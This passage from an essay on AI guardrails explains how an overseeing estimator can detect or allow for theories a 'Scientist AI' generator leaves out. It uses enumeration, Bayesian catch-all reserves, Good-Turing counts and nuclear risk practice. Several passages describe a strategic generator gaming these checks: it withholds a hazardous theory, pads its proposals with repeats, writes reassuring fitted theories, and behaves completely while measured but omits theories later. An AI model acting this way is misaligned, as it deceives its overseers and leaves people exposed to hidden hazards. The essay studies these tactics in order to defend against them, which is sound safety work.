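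The scoring rule is the hardest of the four to settle. Desmond describes a search for equations to explain inflation, the brief, extremely fast expansion of the early universe. Only three measurements are available to test the equations, so the prior has a lot of influence. The prior for short equations favoured exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which is unlikely to come from a sensible physical theory. A prior trained on published theories favoured more ordinary equations, but which ones depended on the operators in the grammar. Such a prior also penalises theories unlike any proposed before, and those might include an AI scientist's most valuable warnings.

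A low score can hide a theory almost as well as leaving it out. In one of these rankings, a well-known theory of inflation came 1,272nd, and few reviewers would read that far. Theories with negligible individual weight can also matter together. A theory seven nats behind the leader has less than a thousandth of the leader's weight, but 1,000 such theories together have 91% of it. The program should therefore recalculate the guardrail's answer from the whole list instead of reporting only the theories near the top.

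Even that answer can be wrong. Desmond and colleagues used a complete list of equations to study how gravity behaves in the outskirts of galaxies. They added up the probabilities of all the equations in which the observed acceleration levels off as the pull of the visible matter becomes very weak, and the total was close to 100%. It was also close to 100% when they repeated the analysis on data simulated from an equation in which the acceleration keeps falling. The list was complete both times, but the data didn't extend far enough to outweigh the prior's bias toward leveling off. A question about an additive in a type of joint that nobody has tested would have the same problem.

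Still, the check replaces a search that reviewers can't see with a few settings they can inspect: the grammar, the limit, the optimiser and the scoring rule. A second team can also run the program again. The list of equations doesn't depend on the data, so Bartlett and colleagues could publish theirs for anyone to reuse. An operator could do the same before any particular decision was at stake, which would make it difficult to adjust the settings to hide one theory.

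### Proving that no theory in the grammar will do

A short proof can sometimes rule out every theory in a grammar without listing any of them. For example, if a grammar has "and" and "or" but lacks "not", no rule in it can express that adding a chemical stops the seals from softening. This limit holds for rules that name one chemical, and joining rules with "and" or "or" preserves it. So if tests show that acid softens the seals and that adding alkali prevents this, no rule in the grammar can explain the results, however long it is.

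In program synthesis, a computer searches a grammar for a program that meets a specification. Computer scientists call a proof that the grammar contains no such program a proof of unrealizability. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2019) describes a tool that found such proofs for 59 of 132 problems about whole numbers. Existing tools had run out of time on them. The method can also prove that no simpler program meets the specification, so an operator could use it to check that a generator hadn't skipped a simpler theory.

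A proof like this could be a warning or a reassurance for the plant. A proof that no rule explains the test results is a warning that the grammar is missing something, which the plant could not tell from the theories' weights alone.

The reassuring kind of proof would show that no theory in the grammar, whatever its size, both fits the records and predicts damage. The grammar's limits could still make the proof misleading. If the grammar lacked "not", the operator could correctly prove that no rule fitting the plant's original records predicts damage from removing the alkali, even though removing it would soften the seals.

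These proofs are also hard to find. *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2020) deals with specifications that consist of examples, the closest case to fitting a theory to records. But a few examples may not be enough to prove that no program works. *Automating Unrealizability Logic* (2024) describes a grammar in which no program can set x equal to y for every possible y, because each program keeps x below some maximum. For any finite set of examples, some program has a high enough maximum to fit them all, so the proof has to cover infinitely many cases at once. *Unrealizability Logic* (2022) provides a general system of rules for reasoning about such problems.

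Measurement errors make it harder to decide which theories to list, because a theory that allows for errors is never strictly refuted. The operator could require a theory to get at least 18 of 20 records right, so that each theory either passes or fails. But a theory that got 17 right would then be left off the list, even if it predicted a disaster.

### Listing every good decision tree

A decision tree sorts cases by asking questions in sequence, such as whether a joint is old and then whether its seals are rubber. Programs normally return a single tree, even though many others may be almost as good. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) describes a method for finding all of these good trees, which together are called the Rashomon set.

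*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) defines the Rashomon set exactly. If the best tree up to a chosen depth has a cost of C*, the set contains every tree up to that depth with a cost of at most (1 + ε) × C*, where ε is a tolerance the operator chooses. Its method also lets people stop the enumeration at any time and use the trees found so far.

Listing every tree that scores close to the best one can reveal the kind of omission that CORELS, the rule-list program, makes when the penalty for adding a rule about a rare hazard exceeds the error the rule removes. Suppose a tree's score is its error rate plus 0.01 for each final category, with lower scores better, and the best tree scores 0.100. Adding a category for old joints that corrects mistakes in 0.5% of cases gives a score of 0.100 − 0.005 + 0.010, or 0.105, so a program that returns only the best tree leaves the hazard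 out. With a tolerance of 10% above the best score, the list includes every tree that scores up to 0.110, including the one with the hazard, but a tolerance of 2% lowers the limit to 0.102 and excludes it.

The set of trees could be very large, but reviewers would not have to read all of it, because a program could run every tree on the proposed action and report whether any predicted a leak. But the trees can use only features in the data, so if nobody has recorded the age of the joints, no tree can take it into account.

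### Checking only part of the list

When the full list is too long, the simplest compromise is to list the shortest theories first and stop when time runs out. The resulting list includes every theory up to some smaller size, but the generator can predict which theories the check will cover.

A random sample would be harder to predict. Suppose the program checks a random tenth of the list for each decision, and the generator doesn't know which tenth. The program then has only a 10% chance of catching any single omission. If the generator leaves out an important theory in 30 separate decisions, the program has about a 96% chance of catching at least one. Random checks could therefore expose repeated omissions, even though they would miss most individual cases.

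This works only if the sample is a reasonable share of the list. A program that checked a billion expressions would cover about 3% of the ten-operator expressions in the simple grammar above, and about one in 14 trillion of those with 20 operators.

Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression*, tried a partial search of this kind. Their program picks up to 200,000 equation structures at random and tries every way of filling each one with operators. With an added technique for simplifying problems, it recovered more known formulas than the leading search programs it was compared with. It still missed sin(x) + sin(x² + x), which was small enough to find, because the sample didn't include the right structure. Sampling more structures raised the chance of finding it but required more computation.

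Their simplifying technique replaces a useful combination of variables with a single new variable. For example, (x₁x₂² + x₁)/x₂ becomes x₁x₂ + z if z stands for x₁/x₂. The program is more likely to find a shorter equation. But it chooses combinations by how much they improve an ordinary statistical fit, so it could overlook one that matters only in rare cases.

A partial search should also record what it has covered. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a program that stores each expression with its equivalent forms so that it doesn't try the same one twice. A reviewer could also use a record like this to see which theories the program had checked.

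### Where listing is practical

Listing works best for problems with few variables, a settled vocabulary and plenty of measurements. Good candidates include how fast an additive corrodes steel at different concentrations and a table of inspections with a handful of yes-or-no features. The table can have only a few features because four yes-or-no features allow 65,536 possible rules, five allow about 4.3 billion and six allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

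A full causal theory of the plant would be far too long to list, but the operator could list simpler statements about hazards. Suppose the plant has 40 kinds of component, counting the seals in old and new joints separately, and the additive could do any of five things to each, such as corroding it or making it swell. Then there are 200 theories in which the additive affects one kind of component, 19,500 in which it affects two, and about 1.2 million in which it affects three. The whole list is about as long as the one Kronberger and colleagues worked through, and theory C is among the first 200.

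The estimator would have to score these theories, because no simple formula measures how well "the additive makes the old seals swell" fits the plant's records. If it had learned too little about seals, it could still give theory C almost no weight, even with C on the list. But C would no longer be left out just because the generator never mentioned it. The operator could also query the estimator directly about each of the 200 simplest theories and have an engineer review any that would mean a serious leak if true, however low the probability the estimator gives.

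## Reserving probability for theories not on the list

Even a complete list of the theories in a grammar will miss the one that matters if that theory lies outside the grammar. Another approach is for the estimator to give part of the probability to the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true. In the cooling-system example, theory A would keep 60%, theory B 25%, and the remaining 15% would go to "something else".

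Reserving probability for unlisted theories stops the estimator from treating the list as complete. But the guardrail still has to estimate how likely a leak is if an unlisted theory is true, and nobody has said what that theory is.

### An early argument about "something else"

In a discussion recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, 1962), George Barnard objected that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to one only if the list includes every hypothesis that could explain the data, and that nobody can write such a list. Leonard Savage replied that anyone can complete a list by adding "something else". He thought its probability was usually very small, though hard to define.

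Savage agreed that alternatives are easy to overlook. Someone who asks for the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal, may consider every temperature and still overlook the possibility that it has no melting point because it turns straight into gas or behaves like glass.

Barnard replied by asking for the chance that a penny lands heads if "something else" is true. Dennis Lindley was content to give the unlisted hypotheses a probability of ε and to make all his other probabilities conditional on none of them being true. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to one. He added that two probabilities of one-third aren't comparable if they depend on different sets of alternatives. Egon Pearson suggested that people start out knowing their probabilities are conditional, but "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

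Using a guardrail with the same 5% threshold for every list repeats the mistake Pearson described. An estimate of 1.3% is reassuring if the list covers nearly every serious possibility, but much less so if it contains only A and B.

The philosopher Abner Shimony included the catch-all in a general account of scientific reasoning in 1970. His main rule, which he restates in *Vindication*, is that every seriously proposed hypothesis should start with enough probability to have a chance of acceptance. The catch-all covers everything that nobody has seriously proposed. Savage expected its probability to be tiny, but Shimony wanted it fairly high, because experience shows that science is difficult and the right theory is often one nobody has thought of yet.

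### What the catch-all predicts

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for each hypothesis as well as a prior. Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 0.25, the same as theory C had in the original example, and let x be the probability of the plant's records if something else is true. The products for A and B are still 0.060 and 0.025, so:

P(something else | data) = 0.25x / (0.085 + 0.25x)

| Value of x | Probability of "something else" after the data |
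|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3% |
| 0.06 | 15% |
| 0.12 | 26% |
| 1 | 75% |

The records alone therefore allow the catch-all any probability between 0% and 75%. To get 15%, somebody has to choose 0.06 for x, the likelihood of theory C, which nobody at the plant has thought of.

In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Salmon calls this likelihood "totally intractable". Some of the theories that nobody has proposed would make the data certain, and others would make the data very unlikely. His alternative of comparing only the listed theories works because the catch-all drops out of the ratio:

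P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

A ratio leaves the guardrail without an estimate of the leak risk, and it can also hide evidence against both theories it compares. In 1831 the physicist David Brewster granted that the wave theory of light had been more successful than any other, but still thought it was false. He had discovered that certain gases remove very narrow bands of colour from sunlight, which neither the wave theory nor Newton's particle theory could explain. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all looked very strong at this point. The ratio between the two theories could not show this, because the discovery counted against both.

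The two soft seals at the plant are a similar case, with a probability of only 0.002 under theory A and 0.004 under theory B. If some other cause would produce that result 5% of the time, the trial raises the catch-all from 15% to about 77%. The 5% is a guess, but any figure above about 0.3% would raise the catch-all. An operator can therefore tell whether the trial should raise or lower it without knowing the exact likelihood, and a catch-all left at 15% after such a trial is too low.

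### Splitting the catch-all

An ordinary Bayesian calculation has no way to add a theory later. If C is not on the list at the start, its probability is zero, and no evidence can raise it. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed Shimony's idea into a method for adding theories, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, describe its main versions:

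- The **vocal** version writes symbols for the catch-all's unknown prior and likelihood and carries them through every calculation.
- The **silent** version leaves the catch-all out and states every probability on the condition that one of the listed theories is true.
- The **hybrid** version is silent until a new theory arrives. It then takes the new theory's prior out of the catch-all's and recalculates.

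Suppose someone at the plant thinks of theory C, and it gets 0.10 of the 0.15 probability reserved for the catch-all. For simplicity, these weights already account for the plant's original records.

| | Before C arrives | After C arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Weight of B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weight of C | not listed | 0.10 |
| Weight of the catch-all | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| A's share of the listed weight | 71% | 63% |
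| B's share of the listed weight | 29% | 26% |
| C's share of the listed weight | none | 11% |
| **Chance of a leak if a listed theory is true** | **1.3%** | **7.5%** |

A is 2.4 times as probable as B in both columns, because adding the new theory reduces the probability of each old one by the same proportion. Nobody has to reconsider how A compares with B. The leak estimate rises above the threshold, so the guardrail now blocks the additive.

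Philosophers disagree about whether the old ratios should always stay fixed. Thinking of a new theory can change how people read the old data. If engineers had taken some dark particles in the water for rust, they might check them again after thinking of seal damage and find that they were rubber, which would weaken B compared with A.

The method applies only after someone has proposed the theory. If the generator withholds C, the catch-all stays undivided and the calculation remains in the first column.

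### When new theories keep arriving

A Bayesian who starts with the true theory on the list will end up making the right predictions with probability one as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that open-minded Bayesians have the same guarantee from the moment someone proposes the true theory if only a limited number of new theories ever arrive, but not if false theories can keep arriving forever.

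The silent version fails because it doesn't limit the weight of a new theory. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the correct theory is already on the list, but someone keeps adding a theory under which the next toss is certain to be tails. If each new theory gets slightly more than 10% of the weight, the predicted chance of tails repeatedly rises above the correct 10%, no matter how many times the coin is tossed.

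In the hybrid version, each new theory gets its prior from a limited reserve. The first might get half of the reserve, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. A small prior is little protection against a theory that someone writes after seeing the data, because it can fit those data perfectly. After 20 tosses of a fair coin, the true theory gives the exact sequence a probability of about one in a million, while a theory written to match the sequence gives it a probability of one. Even if the new theory's prior is a thousand times smaller, it ends up with about a thousand times the weight of the true theory. It then predicts the next toss badly. Later tosses will discredit it, but by then another theory written to fit the data can replace it.

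A generator could therefore also steer answers by adding theories. It could write reassuring theories about the additive, each fitted to the plant's measurements so far. The Scientist AI gives shorter theories higher priors, which offers some protection. A theory that encodes the results of 20 coin tosses needs about 20 extra bits, which lowers its prior by a factor of about a million and roughly cancels the advantage it gains by fitting those results.

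Sterkenburg and de Heide give a new theory no credit for old evidence. They treat it as though it had predicted the past data as well as the existing mixture of theories did, so it starts with a weight equal to its prior and can gain weight only by predicting what happens next. They prove that this, together with the limited reserve, restores the guarantee for predictions of the next outcome, but leave open whether the guarantee extends to predictions about the whole future.

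The repair has a drawback when the new theory is right. Suppose somebody thinks of theory C only after the trial that softened two seals, and C is given a prior of 5% among the listed theories.

| Credit for evidence from before C was proposed | Weight of C | Estimated chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 76% | 46% |
| No credit | 5% | 4.4% |
| No credit, then a second trial with the same result | 84% | 51% |

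In the second row, the guardrail approves the additive even though the plant already has strong evidence against it. A second trial corrects this, so the rule works well where experiments are cheap and the operator can wait for one. It would work badly for an accident that nobody can repeat safely. An operator might do better to give full credit to a theory that an engineer wrote down before the trial, even if the estimator received it only afterwards.

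The guarantee also concerns the long run. It doesn't limit how many bad predictions come before then, and one of them could be about the leak.

### What can be known about an unlisted theory

Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the catch-all's probability unspecified because they see no sensible basis for a number. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, disagrees and defends ordinary Bayesianism with the catch-all included. In the usual form of Bayesianism, anyone who assigns a probability to a statement must also assign one to its denial. A person who considers whether it will rain also considers whether it won't, and the catch-all "neither A nor B" is likewise the denial of "A or B".

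De Canson argues that we can know useful things about a hypothesis without knowing its content. This is a reply to the standard objection that we can't assign a probability to the catch-all because we don't know its content. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book from a friend who loves experimental literature. The recipient has only thought of novels and poetry, but has good reason to expect something else. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed can be confident that the true theory isn't on the current list.

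Ordinary hypotheses can also be obscure. Someone with no training in physics may understand the names of two rival theories no better than "some other theory". Even experts often find it hard to say how evidence bears on theories they know well. De Canson concludes that the difficulty is a matter of degree, and that refusing to use any hypothesis whose probability is unclear would rule out much of what Bayesians do.

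On this view, adding a theory is like learning to tell apart things that used to look the same, and the catch-all needs no special rules. When the person with the book discovers short stories, they divide "something else" into "short stories" and "something else still", just as they might divide poetry into verse and prose poems.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that nothing can be said about the catch-all. An engineer might know that new additives often have effects nobody predicted, and 15% could be a reasonable summary of that experience. But de Canson's examples mostly concern how probable "something else" is, and the guardrail also needs the chance of a leak if something else is true. The 2026 Scientist AI design needs this second probability too, because its average includes the case in which the generator's statements are false. Experience can help estimate it, but only if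 it includes enough cases where we know whether an unexpected effect caused harm.

### From one estimate to a range

If nobody can supply the second number, the guardrail can still calculate upper and lower limits on the chance of a leak. Theory A contributes 0.60 × 1% and theory B contributes 0.25 × 2%, for a total of 1.1%. The catch-all contributes between 0% and its full 15%, so the chance of a leak is between 1.1% and 16.1%, and the 5% threshold falls inside that range.

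| Chance of a leak if neither A nor B is true | Overall estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | Approve |
| 1.3% | 1.3% | Approve |
| 26% | 5.0% | At the threshold |
| 60% | 10.1% | Block |
| 100% | 16.1% | Block |

The second row gives the same answer as leaving out the catch-all and rescaling A and B. This amounts to assuming that the unlisted theories are, on average, as harmless as the listed ones. That assumption may be wrong if the generator chose which theories to leave out.

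The range also makes the reviewers' task easier, because they only have to judge whether a leak would be more or less than 26% likely if the additive did something other than A or B, and don't have to name the missing theory.

The cautious rule would refuse any action whose range reaches above 5%. With a fixed reserve of 15%, it would block every action, because the upper limit would always be at least 15%. It would allow the additive only if the reserve were below about 3.8%. A useful reserve must therefore vary between decisions. Replacing a pump with an identical one might justify a reserve of 1%. If the chance of a leak were 0.5% under the listed theories, the range would run from about 0.5% to 1.5%, and the work could go ahead.

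Refusing has risks too, because the plant's present additive may also have effects that nobody has listed. Shimony makes the related point that experimental inquiry stops if suspicion of unspecified biases undermines every check of a hypothesis. Years of safe operation are a good reason to give the present additive a smaller reserve, but the operator should apply the same test to both additives.

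Experience of this kind can narrow the range without identifying any theory. Suppose 59 similar plants have each used the new additive for a year with no serious leak. If the true chance of a leak were 5% a year or more, there would be less than a 5% chance of a record that clean. This holds whatever might cause a leak, but it depends on the plants being similar in the ways that matter. If all 59 had new joints, for example, their record would provide no evidence about theory C.

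The operator could also try the additive in one isolated circuit that includes some old joints. The trial leaves the catch-all's probability unchanged at first, but it limits any damage and may reveal a theory missing from the list.

### Who sets the reserve

A generator that sets its own reserve can claim its list is nearly complete whenever that suits it, so someone or something else has to set the reserve. The estimator is a better candidate, but it may miss the same hazards as the generator if it learned about hazards from the generator's proposals. The operator and the additive's supplier both have money at stake. With a reserve of 4%, the additive's upper limit is 5.2% and the guardrail blocks it, while with a reserve of 3%, the limit is 4.3% and the guardrail approves it. Few people could justify choosing one reserve over the other, so whoever sets it can decide the outcome. Intuition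 is also unreliable, since people in the fault-tree experiments gave too little probability to causes they couldn't see.

Past results offer a firmer basis. Salmon treats a prior as the best estimate of how often hypotheses of a certain kind succeed, and an operator can similarly estimate how often lists miss the cause of a serious leak. Suppose similar plants made 1,000 changes, recorded a list of theories before each one, and had 12 serious leaks from causes that weren't on the list. Unlisted causes then add about 1.2 percentage points to the risk of a typical change. This figure combines the chance that a cause is missing from the list with the chance that it leads to a leak, so the operator doesn't need to estimate them separately. Adding it to the 1.1% from A and B gives 2.3%, and the guardrail approves.

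The answer depends heavily on which changes count as similar. If 100 of the 1,000 changes involved new chemicals, and those 100 accounted for nine of the 12 leaks, the addition is nine percentage points, the total is 10.1%, and the guardrail blocks the additive. Someone independent should choose the comparison group before anyone knows which decision it will affect.

Shimony had a similar problem deciding which hypotheses count as seriously proposed. He looked at the circumstances in which people had guessed well before, and expected the criteria to change with experience. Relying on past success is reasonable for scientists, whose skill changes slowly, but less so for an AI generator. Retraining can change a generator suddenly, and a generator with a goal could write complete lists while the operator was measuring its record and omit theories afterwards.

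### Counting theories that appear only once

There is also a statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It uses the number of things that appear exactly once:

estimated unseen share = number of theories seen once / number of draws

Suppose the generator proposes 200 theories, with many repeats, and ten theories appear only once. The estimate is 10/200, or 5%. This works because a proposal picked at random from the 200 has a 5% chance of being a theory that doesn't appear among the other 199, so a further proposal should have roughly a 5% chance of being new.

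The method needs a reliable way to tell when two theories are the same. If the ten single theories were all rewordings of "the additive is inert", the right count would be zero.

Even if the count is accurate, the 5% describes only what the generator will propose. It equals the probability that the true theory is missing from the list only if the generator proposes theories in proportion to their probability. The Scientist AI is trained to do this, but the guarantee is weakest for theories the search has never reached.

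A strategic generator can make the estimate meaningless. An honest generator would propose theory C in about 15% of its draws, or 30 out of 200. A generator that withholds C can fill those 30 draws with repetitions of A and B. Ten theories still appear only once, so the estimate is still 5%. If the generator also proposes each of its other theories at least twice, the estimate falls to zero. A theory that it never proposes won't appear in the counts, however many more draws the operator requests.

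The method is more trustworthy when the generator doesn't control the draws. For example, an operator could sort 200 past leaks from many plants by cause. If ten causes appeared only once, about 5% of further leaks from the same kinds of plant should have a cause not seen before. A new additive could still raise that share, because the old records come from plants that didn't use it.

### Incompleteness in nuclear risk analysis

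Nuclear engineers have worked with incomplete lists for decades. They estimate the risk of an accident by combining fault trees with diagrams of how a failure could develop. In 1978 a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the first large American study of this kind. The committee concluded that such trees can never be mathematically complete, and that analysts should try to show that whatever they left out adds little to the risk.

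The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now treats incompleteness as a separate category of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns numbers in the model, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty concerns the choice between different ways of representing the same process. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out. Some omissions are known, such as earthquakes in a study that doesn't cover them. Analysts can calculate a worst case for these or restrict what they use the study for. For unknown omissions, the Commission relies on safety margins, monitoring and defence in depth, which means having several barriers so that no single failure leads to disaster.

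A missing cause can matter more than everything on the list. Suppose two safety pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million demands. But if a fire in a shared cable room also disables both once in 10,000 demands, leaving out the fire understates the risk of losing both pumps by a factor of about 100. In 1975, at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cable insulation, and the fire disabled several safety systems at once.

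Nuclear engineers mostly deal with innocent omissions, where a fault is missing from the fault tree because nobody thought of it. Their physical barriers also help against strategic omissions, because a good barrier works whatever the cause of the accident. At the cooling plant, automatic valves that stopped nine out of ten leaks from becoming serious would cut the top of the range from 16.1% to 1.6%, and the guardrail could approve the additive without anyone discovering theory C. The operator would first have to make sure that the valves didn't contain the same rubber as the old joints.
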